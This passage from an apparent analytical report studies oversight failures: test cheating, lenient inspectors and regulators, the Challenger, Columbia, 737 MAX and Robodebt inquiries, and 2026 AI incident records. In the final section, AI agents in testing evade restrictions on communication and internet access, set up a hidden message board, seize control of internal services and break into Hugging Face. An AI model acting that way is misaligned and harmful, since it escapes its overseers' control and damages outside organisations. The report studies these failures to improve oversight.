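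Cheating also rose with the stakes. From 1996 schools with very low reading scores risked closure or the removal of their staff, and the city soon began holding back pupils who failed the tests. In classes well below average, each change raised the cheating rate by roughly half a percentage point, compared with a base rate of 1.1%. The rate did not rise significantly in stronger classes, whose teachers had little to fear. Teachers cheated less when cheating was harder, as in mixed-age classes where pupils sat two different tests. The threat alone was apparently enough to increase cheating, since no elementary school had lost its staff under the policy during these years.

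If Chicago had kept only total scores, the researchers could not have looked for odd answers. An overseer who receives only an AI developer's summary result cannot look for them either. If she also received each question, answer and mark, she could at least look for gains that appear on some questions but not on others of similar difficulty. But the traces Chicago's teachers left came from pencil and paper, and a developer could produce a misleading score without leaving any of them.

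### Garages that compete to pass cars

In the cases so far, people improved their own results, but a private inspector may have a reason to improve somebody else's if she wants that person's business. New York State licenses garages to test cars for excessive emissions and fixes the price, so garages can attract customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. An owner whose car fails is 11% less likely to bring it back to the same garage the next year, and the garage stands to lose far more in repair work than the test fee of $11 to $27.

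In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages and other testing sites from 2007 to 2010. They compared sites with more or fewer rivals within a fifth of a mile, controlling for each car's model, age and mileage, and for the area and year. Overall, 93% of cars passed, and each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points.

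The effect is small as a share of all cars but larger as a share of those that fail. About 7,000 of every 100,000 cars fail, and one more rival means that roughly 90 of these pass instead. The researchers' calculations suggest that the first rival has about three times this average effect, and that the pass rate keeps rising until there are about five or six rivals.

Nobody watched the mechanics, so Bennett and colleagues infer leniency from pass rates. Perhaps garages cluster where people look after their cars, or mechanics in busy areas learn to do better repairs. Three further comparisons make these explanations less likely:

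- Sites that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police or university fleets, cannot lose customers to a neighbour. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.
- Rules made it easier to cheat on cars built before 2001. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but its self-checks then stay incomplete until someone has driven it for a while. The test tolerated two incomplete checks on older cars and one on newer cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 points for older cars and by almost nothing for newer ones.
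- New garages, which badly need customers, responded to rivals more strongly than established ones did.

To explain the result, an unobserved difference between neighbourhoods would have to follow all these patterns. The change in the rules is the most convincing evidence, because cars from 2000 and 2001 are otherwise much alike. It also suggests a remedy, since tightening the test removed most of the opportunity for competition to do harm without changing who paid the mechanic.

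The leniency persisted even though state officials audited every site at least once in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The study gives reason to doubt that more AI audit firms will mean better audits, at least while developers choose their own auditors. The comparison is weaker where customers value a strict audit. A developer selling to hospitals might prefer an auditor the hospitals trust, whereas a car owner gains nothing extra by passing at a strict garage.

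### Two supervisors for the same bank

Public regulators also differ in how strictly they apply the same rules, though they do not compete for customers in this way. In the United States, state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule that neither the banks nor the supervisors choose. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used these rotations to compare the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same bank.

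Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors partly undid these downgrades by upgrading banks more often when their turn came. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital under federal supervision. Each bank was compared with itself under the two kinds of supervisor, so state supervisors cannot have looked lenient merely because they had safer banks.

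The rotation cannot show a bank's true condition, so the federal supervisors' tougher ratings could have been too harsh. But in states whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid their government assistance. This is weaker evidence than the rotation, because states differ in many ways, but it suggests that leniency did harm.

The four economists found no evidence that state officials went easy on banks because they hoped to work for them. The differences had more to do with how much supervisors weighed the local economy and, to some extent, with the supervisors' resources. A state official may reasonably fear that a downgrade will lead a bank to lend less to local businesses, and rules against taking industry jobs would not change decisions based on that fear.

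Governments could use the same method on AI regulators by having two agencies take turns reviewing the same developer. A consistent difference between the agencies would show that at least one was applying the rules badly, but not which one. The developer might also have replaced the system between reviews, which could explain a difference.

### The next employer

In theory, the hope of a job in industry can make an official either lenient or strict, and two sets of American records provide evidence, one for leniency and the other for strictness.

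Patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves legal protection, and many later work for companies or law firms that apply for patents. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann matched examiners' decisions with their later careers. Examiners granted between a tenth and a fifth more patents to the firms that later hired them. They also granted more patents to other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting.

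The whole effect is unlikely to come from examiners joining firms whose inventions they admire, and whose applications they would have approved more often anyway. Later inventors cited the extra patents less often than one would expect if those patents had protected unusually good work, and examiners were also generous towards firms that never hired them. The evidence is indirect, because citations are only a proxy for quality and no record contains an examiner's reasons.

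The pattern was the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American financial law. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They judged how tough the enforcement was in each case by measures such as the damages recovered and whether the chief executive was a defendant. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher than their colleagues, which fits the idea that they were advertising their skill.

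Ability could produce the same result, since a talented lawyer wins more in court and gets better job offers, whatever her motives. The data also include only cases that the SEC chose to bring. If a lawyer hoping for a job persuaded her superiors to drop an investigation, it would not be among the 284 cases, so the study would miss the most important kind of leniency.

Patent examiners and trial lawyers also have different career incentives. An examiner who grants a patent gives something valuable to a possible future employer. A trial lawyer's next employer is usually a law firm that wants somebody who can win, rather than the company she is suing. Bans on changing sides treat both kinds of official alike, and an official who evaluates AI models may be in either position. If only a handful of developers can use her skills, the company whose model she approves today could employ her next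 year. If auditors and law firms also want people like her, a reputation for finding dangerous faults may help her career more than a favour to a developer.

### Autonomy and monitoring in Nigeria

Agencies must also decide how closely to monitor their own staff. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, combined independent engineers' assessments of about 4,700 public projects in Nigeria with a survey of management in the 63 civil service organisations responsible for them. Unlike the English hospital data, these assessments did not rely on officials reporting their own success.

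One study compared organisations by how much autonomy they gave staff and how much they relied on incentives and monitoring. An increase of one standard deviation in autonomy was associated with a project completion rate about 18% higher. The same increase in incentives and monitoring was associated with a rate about 14% lower. The multitask problem is one possible reason for the lower rate, if monitoring drew effort into paperwork.

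The main threat is reverse causation, because these management practices were not assigned at random. A manager may monitor staff closely because their projects are already failing or because she suspects corruption, and trust them when the projects are going well. Researchers can allow for differences in the type and difficulty of projects, but they cannot observe everything that led a manager to tighten control.

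Inspecting a company also differs from finishing a project. Everyone involved in building a clinic can at least say they want it finished, whereas a company may gain a great deal when an inspector does less. The Nigerian results are a good reason not to respond to every failure of oversight with more targets and reports, but they are much less useful for deciding how far to trust an official whose decisions are worth millions to the company she regulates.

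## Official inquiries into disasters and failed public systems

Administrative records usually show what officials decided but seldom why. An official inquiry can often find out why, because it can demand internal documents and question staff. Some of the most detailed inquiries concern two American space shuttles, the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments.

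### Challenger: how damage became acceptable

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two solid-fuel rocket boosters in segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings. The rings were not designed to be eroded by hot gas. On several of the 24 flights before the Challenger accident, gas burned past the first ring in a joint, but the second ring held.

Diane Vaughan describes NASA's response in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. Engineers tested the joint after the first damage, thought they understood it and accepted it. The next few launches went well, but when the damage returned, NASA waived its requirements for the rings instead of halting flights to redesign the joint. Engineers also added a heat-resistant putty. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept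 coming back.

Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. An invented example shows how each step can look reasonable. The design allows no erosion, but one flight wears away a tenth of a ring's thickness. Engineers analyse the damage and conclude that the joint could survive twice as much. When a later flight erodes a fifth of a ring, they compare this with the new limit rather than with zero, and find it just acceptable. Another analysis then supports a limit of a third. Each decision follows a safe landing and is supported by a calculation, but the engineers would now accept the loss of a third of a ring in a joint that was meant to have no erosion.

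In *System Effects*, Vaughan argues that the warnings were also hard to interpret at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none. Some came from circumstances so unusual that engineers did not expect them to recur. Others became so frequent that they looked like normal operation. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, was less sympathetic, writing that erosion was a clue that something was wrong and that nobody could infer safety from it.

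Hours before Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986, Thiokol engineers advised NASA not to fly below 53°F (12°C), but they did not have enough data to persuade the managers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

The presidential commission, led by William Rogers, found that NASA had required the contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe, when it should have required proof that it was safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the next shuttle disaster, summarises the commission's other findings. NASA's effort to fly more often had compressed training and left it short of spare parts. Managers who knew about the O-rings had not told their superiors everything, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if the people deciding had known all the facts.

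Vaughan disagrees that individuals hid bad news. She writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem and its history. Senior reviewers depended on analysis by the project engineers, who had already classed the damage as acceptable. NASA's internal safety staff could not run independent tests, and an outside safety panel visited only occasionally. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides up its work conceals how serious a problem is, even when nobody intends to conceal it.

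These explanations call for different remedies. If managers withheld information, NASA could fix the problem by replacing them and tightening the reporting rules, as it did. But if Vaughan is right, their replacements would read the same reassuring analyses and reach the same conclusions. She also has to explain why NASA grounded the shuttle for other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. She argues that NASA delayed flights for obvious dangers but not for ambiguous ones that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

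### Columbia: the same pattern again

When Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

NASA's original specifications barred the external tank from shedding any debris that could endanger the shuttle, whose heat-resistant tiles were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. But debris damaged the shuttle on every flight, starting with the first in 1981, after which NASA replaced more than 300 tiles. The most serious losses of foam from the tank came from a ramp where it was attached to the shuttle. The board traced how NASA's response to the damage changed.

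| Date | What happened | How NASA handled it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | First known loss of foam from the ramp | Closed the problem after repairing the tiles, without dealing with the foam |
| December 1988 | Debris from a booster knocked off a tile, and a metal plate underneath may have prevented a burn-through | Had the crew inspect the damage by camera during the flight |
| June 1992 | Third known loss from the ramp, with the largest area of tile damage so far | One office called the risk "accepted", while another said there was no safety issue |
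| October 2002 | Sixth known loss from the ramp | Declined to class it as an anomaly that had to be resolved before the next launch |
| January 2003 | Foam from the ramp hit Columbia's wing | Declined to obtain photographs of the wing in orbit |

After the October 2002 foam loss, managers asked for an analysis of the cause, but they launched the next flight before the analysis was due and then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight. At the review before the first of these two launches, NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp area would not shed foam. Its calculation covered 61 flights and treated the left and right ramps alike, although only the left had ever lost foam. The 99% probably came from counting one loss among 122 ramps, a rate of about 0.8%. The board counted seven losses from the left ramp in the 72 flights with usable photographs,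 a rate of about 10%. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss over the next two flights was 19%, compared with 2% using the safety office's figure.

Managers also had a deadline, because NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and its political support depended partly on keeping that promise. By late 2002 it needed to fly ten missions in less than 16 months. The shuttle and station managers briefed NASA's head every month, and typically used more than half their slides to show how many spare days remained. Senior managers told the board that there was no undue pressure, but the board believed the staff, who said that there was.

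During Columbia's flight, photo analysts found the foam strike on the second day and emailed a video clip of it to hundreds of people. Engineers asked three times for images of the wing from military or intelligence sources. On the seventh day a manager began arranging them, but a more senior manager stopped him. A computer model built for much smaller impacts predicted that the foam could have gone through the wing's protection, but the engineers discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage. The engineers had to prove that the crew was in danger to get photographs, which they could hardly do without photographs. Some later told the accident investigation board that they had feared ridicule if they pressed the point, and safety staff who attended the meetings did not challenge anyone.

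Seventeen years earlier, the Rogers Commission had recommended an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. The agency set up the office but did not give it that authority, and local safety staff still relied on funding from the programmes they checked. Meanwhile, the shuttle's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. Vaughan argues that the commission made this relapse more likely by blaming managers and saying little about the White House and Congress, which set the budget.

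The board believed that NASA's management practices had caused the accident as much as the foam had. Warwick reported for Flight International that the board doubted renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. NASA made changes, but even the physical problem was hard to solve. According to BTW Media, a review group judged the agency to have met 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight, and the shuttle shed another large piece of foam on that flight.

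### The 737 MAX: pilots as the backup

Boeing's 737 MAX was the latest version of an aircraft that American regulators first certified in 1967. Boeing wanted it to handle like earlier 737s so that airlines would not have to pay for much extra training. The company added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down and relied on a single sensor.

In late 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a flight simulator. He described the result as catastrophic. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assumes that pilots will react to such a fault within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but that the committee found no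 record of Boeing telling the FAA. The chief engineer of the MAX programme told the committee that he had not heard of the test until 2020. Boeing also left MCAS out of the information it gave pilots, with the FAA's permission.

The FAA delegates part of aircraft certification to the manufacturer's own employees. They know the aircraft far better than most officials could, but they work for both the FAA and the manufacturer, and only the manufacturer pays their salaries and decides their promotions. At Boeing, the person in charge of this arrangement was also a company vice-president. Delegation does not explain every failure. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. In those cases, the agency's staff had noticed a problem, but its managers made the wrong decision.

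A Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had caused its flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA formally analysed the risk but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software. On 27 November a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the redesign might take about six weeks. Fifteen weeks later, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157 people.

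The risk of keeping a faulty aircraft model in service until it is repaired depends heavily on how long the repair takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault will cause one crash every two years on average. The chance of a crash is about 6% within six weeks and about 13% within fifteen. A regulator who relies on the manufacturer's optimistic repair date will therefore underestimate the danger, even if her estimate of the crash rate is correct. She should set a date for grounding the aircraft if the repair is late, because each further delay of a few weeks will seem to add only a small risk.

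Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told the committee that what the agency had learned after the first crash, including the reliance on one sensor, did not raise serious red flags for him. The design assumed that pilots would intervene. Boeing likewise told the pilots' union that a trained pilot was part of the system. But pilots needed to know about MCAS to act as its backup, and they had never heard of it.

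The committee called this regulatory capture. The overruled experts are good evidence for that view, though managers sometimes have sound reasons to disagree with engineers. The committee's Democratic staff also wrote the report without the Republican members. The missing simulator result suggests a different problem, because even a regulator with no sympathy for Boeing could not have acted on a test it didn't know about. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the aircraft had complied with the regulations. If so, stricter enforcement of the existing rules might not have prevented the crashes.

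### Robodebt: five years of unlawful debts

Under the scheme now known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services checked whether people had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. It took each person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, so she would appear to have under-reported her earnings and to owe money.

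Human Services drew up the Robodebt proposal in June 2014 without identifying any legal obstacle. That October it told the Department of Social Services about the proposal, and that department's lawyers advised in November that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, there is no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. The government adopted the scheme in its 2015 budget, started with a pilot and expanded it in later budgets. In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

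Many groups objected over the next four years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal repeatedly rejected the use of averaging and that several oversight agencies held inquiries. In September 2017, when people were already questioning whether averaging was legal, lawyers at Social Services asked for new advice that would justify it (Neilson, 2023, *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*). The scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action, reduced the averaged debts to zero and apologised.

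The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. When the Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021, the judge gave a narrower count of about 433,000 people, from whom the government had claimed at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts and collected about A$751 million. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

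Officials had clear incentives to keep the scheme going. Ministers wanted savings, and it is awkward to cancel a scheme once the budget counts on the money. Savings were also easy to measure, while nobody's targets included the number of people wrongly accused of owing money. In her preface to the report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote that there had been remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and described how far public servants had gone to oblige ministers.

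NASA's managers mostly believed that their shuttles were safe, but Holmes found "dishonesty and collusion" to keep Robodebt's lack of a legal basis from coming to light. Normalisation of deviance is therefore a poor explanation for at least some of what happened, and better training in recognising risk would have helped little. Lawyers identified the problem before the scheme began, and nearly all of the five-year delay was in deciding to stop it.

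Robodebt was a simple calculation, not an AI system that had learned from data, but it is closer to many government uses of AI than a rocket or an airliner is. When a caseworker mistakenly averages incomes by hand, she does so one case at a time and a colleague may correct her, but an automated system can repeat the mistake in hundreds of thousands of cases before a court rules on one.

### What inquiries can and cannot establish

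Emails, minutes and sworn testimony are strong evidence of who knew what and when. It is much harder to establish whether an organisation's habits before a disaster helped to cause it.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 organisations have dismissed a safety warning and 100 never have. Nine organisations in the first group have a disaster, and so does one in the second. The risk is 1% in both groups, but inquiries will find a dismissed warning in nine disasters out of ten, which looks like strong evidence that dismissing warnings leads to disaster. Investigators would discover that the risks were equal only if they also examined the 990 organisations that had no disaster, and governments do not set up official inquiries to do that.

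Hindsight creates a second difficulty. In 2002, a foam strike was one of many anomalies that engineers were following, most of which never hurt anyone. It stands out in the files now that everyone knows foam destroyed the shuttle. The Columbia board knew this and tried to reconstruct how decisions had looked to the people making them. Even so, investigators search for warnings that match the accident, and in any large organisation they will probably find some.

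Comparisons within one organisation help with both difficulties. The Columbia board compared the debris strikes of 1988 and 2003. NASA knew of both by the second day of the flight. In 1988 it told the crew to inspect the damage at once, and in 2003 it refused to look. The agency and the type of vehicle were the same, so the technology alone cannot explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because Columbia was not carrying the robotic arm that the 1988 crew had used, but it doesn't assume that careful organisations never have accidents.

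Inquiries may also resemble one another because the same people or ideas shaped them. Vaughan worked on the Columbia board's staff after publishing her book on Challenger, so the board's finding that the pattern had returned is not fully independent confirmation of her theory. Politics also affects which failures a country investigates. The government that set up the Robodebt commission had promised it in an election campaign against the party responsible for the scheme, though this does not make the commission's documents less reliable.

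### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Researchers have long disagreed about whether better organisation can prevent disasters in dangerous technologies. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have disasters however hard people try to prevent them. In these systems, parts interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators may not be able to see, and trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Operators need freedom to improvise when they face unplanned interactions, but they need strict procedures set in advance when trouble spreads that quickly. Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both.

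He was also sceptical of adding safety devices, because each one can interact with everything already there. A system of 20 parts has 190 possible pairs, and a twenty-first part adds 20 more.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Karlene Roberts, studied how some organisations run dangerous operations, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, for years with few accidents. According to Kroll and colleagues' summary of this research, highly reliable organisations tend to treat small irregularities as problems to investigate, value maintenance, and make clear who is accountable for each decision. After a failure, they look for ways to improve the system before they look for someone to blame. They also give people overlapping responsibilities, so that one person can catch another's mistake.

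Whether overlapping checks help depends on how people respond to them. If two inspectors each miss 10% of faults for unrelated reasons, together they miss 1%. If they use the same faulty instrument, the second may catch nothing the first missed, and they still miss 10%. If each relaxes because the other is there and misses 40%, together they miss 16%, which is worse than the 10% one careful inspector would miss.

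The evidence on both sides has a selection problem. Perrow started from accidents, and the Berkeley group from organisations with good records, some of which may have been lucky. Supporters of each theory can also explain away awkward cases. Perrow's followers can say that a safe organisation has not yet had its accident, and defenders of high reliability can say that a failed one was never truly reliable. The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to get around this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying near misses involving American nuclear weapons, which had a record of no accidental detonations. He found more dangerous incidents than high reliability theory would suggest.

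The four inquiries offer little support for Perrow's central claim, because none of these disasters required a combination of events too complicated to foresee. Robodebt's error was simple arithmetic, engineers had watched the O-ring and foam problems for years, and MCAS relied on one sensor. Perrow may still be right about other systems, and Kroll and colleagues regard Chernobyl as a case in which parts working as designed combined to cause a catastrophe. But the four cases suggest that an organisation can fail badly at problems it already understands, long before it faces ones too complicated to foresee.

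The safety engineer Nancy Leveson takes a position between the two, which Kroll and colleagues adopt. In her view, an added control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. The best solution is to redesign the system so that the hazard disappears, which reduces both risk and complexity. An AI company faces the same choice when it adds a second model to filter the first model's answers. The filter may catch mistakes, but if the two models learned from similar data, they may share blind spots.

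### From past disasters to AI

Kroll and colleagues identify six organisational failings behind past disasters and argue that AI developers are repeating them. They draw mostly on published investigations for the disasters, but their evidence about AI varies much more in quality.

| Failing | Past disaster | Parallel in AI or other software | How well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimating risk | Challenger | A healthcare model that used cost as a proxy for illness; developers who treat test scores as proof of safety | A published study supports the first; the second is an argument |
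| Bad incentives | 737 MAX | Companies that reward releases and give safety reviewers no veto | Argued by analogy |
| Constant rushing | Chernobyl | Unfinished products that others come to depend on; talk of an AI race | Argued by analogy |
| Suppressing bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Instagram's neglect of research on harm to teenage girls | Testimony from a former employee |
| Assuming that safe parts make a safe whole | Chernobyl | Reliance on filters and guard models | Argued by analogy, with examples from ordinary software |
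| Shifting the blame | Air France flight 447 | A fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car | Shown for one accident |

The Uber case is the closest match. In 2018 one of the company's self-driving test cars failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who was there to take over if the software failed. People are bad at this task because their attention drifts when they are not in control. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure of the wider system. Boeing put the MAX's pilots in a similar position, and a company that makes a nurse responsible for checking a medical chatbot may be doing the same.

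The three parallels argued by analogy are plausible, but nobody has shown that the problems they describe have caused an AI disaster. Schedule pressure contributed to the loss of Columbia, and AI companies face it too, but they may not respond as NASA did. Shuttle managers had a single vehicle design and a fixed date, while an AI company can often release a weaker version of a product or limit who may use it. Investigators would need internal records to find out whether schedule pressure harms safety work at these companies, and so far outsiders have mostly had to rely on former employees and journalists.

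Kroll and colleagues give an example of technology companies managing risk well. Many large online services use an "error budget", a limit on how much a service may fail. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used those minutes, the team postpones new features until the service is stable. Managers can usually override the rule, but they must explain why afterwards. The method works because managers agree to it before they know which launch it will delay. NASA's safety staff had no such agreement to cite when the foam analysis was late.

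An outage, however, is easy to measure and costs the company money within minutes, whereas a biased or dangerous answer may be hard to measure and have no immediate financial cost. An error budget for harm would therefore need a way to measure harm, and nobody yet has one for the most serious risks. A company could still adopt the simpler part of the idea by deciding in advance which test results would stop a release.

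A future inquiry into an AI disaster would also need records to examine. Aircraft carry flight recorders, and large construction projects keep checklists of who approved each change. Software tools automatically save every version of the code, but Kroll and colleagues note that developers record changes in a system's goals and requirements informally at best. Investigators might therefore be able to reconstruct exactly what an AI system did but not learn who had agreed to release it or which warnings those people had read.

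## Incident records of AI companies

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI itself wrote the fullest public account of how its staff handled the weeks around the breach. The account is less independent than an official inquiry, but it includes enough dates to trace the warnings through the company.

### Eight weeks of warnings

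OpenAI did not allow agents in many of that spring's training runs to contact each other or use the internet, but an internal team noticed in late May that agents were doing both, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that responders traced the alert to agents that were exchanging messages and moving around the company's internal network during a test of hacking ability. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

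A week later, heavy agent activity made an internal service fail. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. Over that day and the next, the responders took the service offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But the leaders handling this incident did not know that agents had set up a message board, or understand why communication between agents mattered. Tests of hacking ability resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and from 11 to 13 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

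Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the next day whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's responders to investigate what looked like a separate problem on their own network. The next day they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and warned the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. This was about 55 days after the internal team saw the first signs, around 26 May.

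### Why the tests went on

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not know about the break-in at Hugging Face until a week after it happened. OpenAI had software to monitor the reasoning that its models write out as they work, but had used it mainly on internal coding rather than on research. Wider monitoring is a sensible remedy for this lack of information, which was one part of the failure.

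By 5 July, colleagues already had the information the leaders needed. One team had seen the message board in late May, and on-call responders had seen it on 27 June. OpenAI has not explained whom either group told. Its report suggests that the warning may not have been passed on because such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. On 5 July, staff dealt with the immediate problem, a compromised service, by rebuilding it. This also wiped the message board, which removed the most visible sign of the wider problem but did not change the agents' tendency to get around restrictions.

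The decision on 27 June had a different cause. The on-call staff knew what the agents were doing and still saw no need to stop them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning, so outsiders can only guess why the staff made this decision. One innocent explanation is that they took an alarm as a sign that the test was working, since a test of hacking ability is meant to produce hacking. Schedule pressure is another possibility. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted in *The Straits Times*, reports that executives set aside an earlier warning because tests had to move quickly to keep release dates, though that does not establish what the on-call staff were thinking in June.

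The staff's incentives may also have mattered. Suppose that stopping a test loses a day's work and that 5% of such alerts point to something serious. The company then benefits from stopping if a serious incident would lose it more than 20 days' work. The Hugging Face breach led to weeks of halted training. But a team that loses a day will complain to the responder who stopped its test, whereas usually nobody complains if she lets a test run. Prendergast found the same imbalance in agencies that rely on complaints.

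OpenAI's new rules address part of this problem. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that NASA applied before the Challenger launch. However, the rule might not have changed the decision in June, because responders had already established that the alert was genuine but thought it unimportant. A new list of behaviours that staff must escalate is more relevant because it includes unauthorised coordination between agents, though OpenAI was still developing the list in August. OpenAI also promised to settle who has the right to pause a test, which suggests that this had been unclear.

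OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the working practices behind its response. By late November it had apparently published no findings. The outside researchers it invited were asked to investigate only 7 to 13 July, so the company's own brief account is almost the only evidence about the decisions in May and June.

### How long each stage took

Three other cases from 2026 allow a rough comparison. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Google confirmed in September that it had experienced a similar problem in May. The third case involved OpenAI and a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people.

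| Case | Event | Company learned of its role | Company told those affected | Company made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
| Google | May | Unclear | Unclear | September |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | Unclear |

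OpenAI made a public statement about the Hugging Face break-in ten days after it began, by far the fastest of the three companies. Anthropic took at least 13 weeks from its earliest breach, and Google took at least three months. The difference may owe more to Hugging Face than to OpenAI, because Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and published a notice that OpenAI's responders could compare with what they had found. When a victim notices nothing, the developer has to find the breach in its own records, perhaps months later.

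In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the government 84 days after the event. It learned of the problem at some point in August, so detection took between 44 and 74 days, and the company then waited between 10 and 40 days before giving notice. Detection was the longer stage even if OpenAI learned of the problem at the start of August. But the wait after detection is hard to blame on monitoring. The affected agency could have used that time to check its own systems, though OpenAI may have needed some of it to establish what had happened.

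Correction also took longer than the table suggests. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the breach, but on 29 July they found another version still running. It was doing little, and nothing suggests it caused harm. Correcting a fault takes longer when a company has to find every copy of an experimental model than when it can replace a single product on its servers.

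Companies may also disclose very little in a public statement. On 24 July, three days after acknowledging its role, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, while executives elsewhere in the industry demanded details, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face published a detailed account on 29 July. OpenAI published its report on 26 August and attributed the five-week delay to a review with outside advisers. That is quick compared with official inquiries, but other developers running similar tests had to wait for most of the lessons.

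EU law did not clearly require OpenAI to report the breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But the duty begins when a model goes on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was never put on the market. American officials had to ask for information instead. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes how fifteen states demanded transparency from the company, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena.

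### Promises under competition

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its written rules for developing more capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 replaced this pledge with a promise to publish plans for its safety work and regular reports on risk. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

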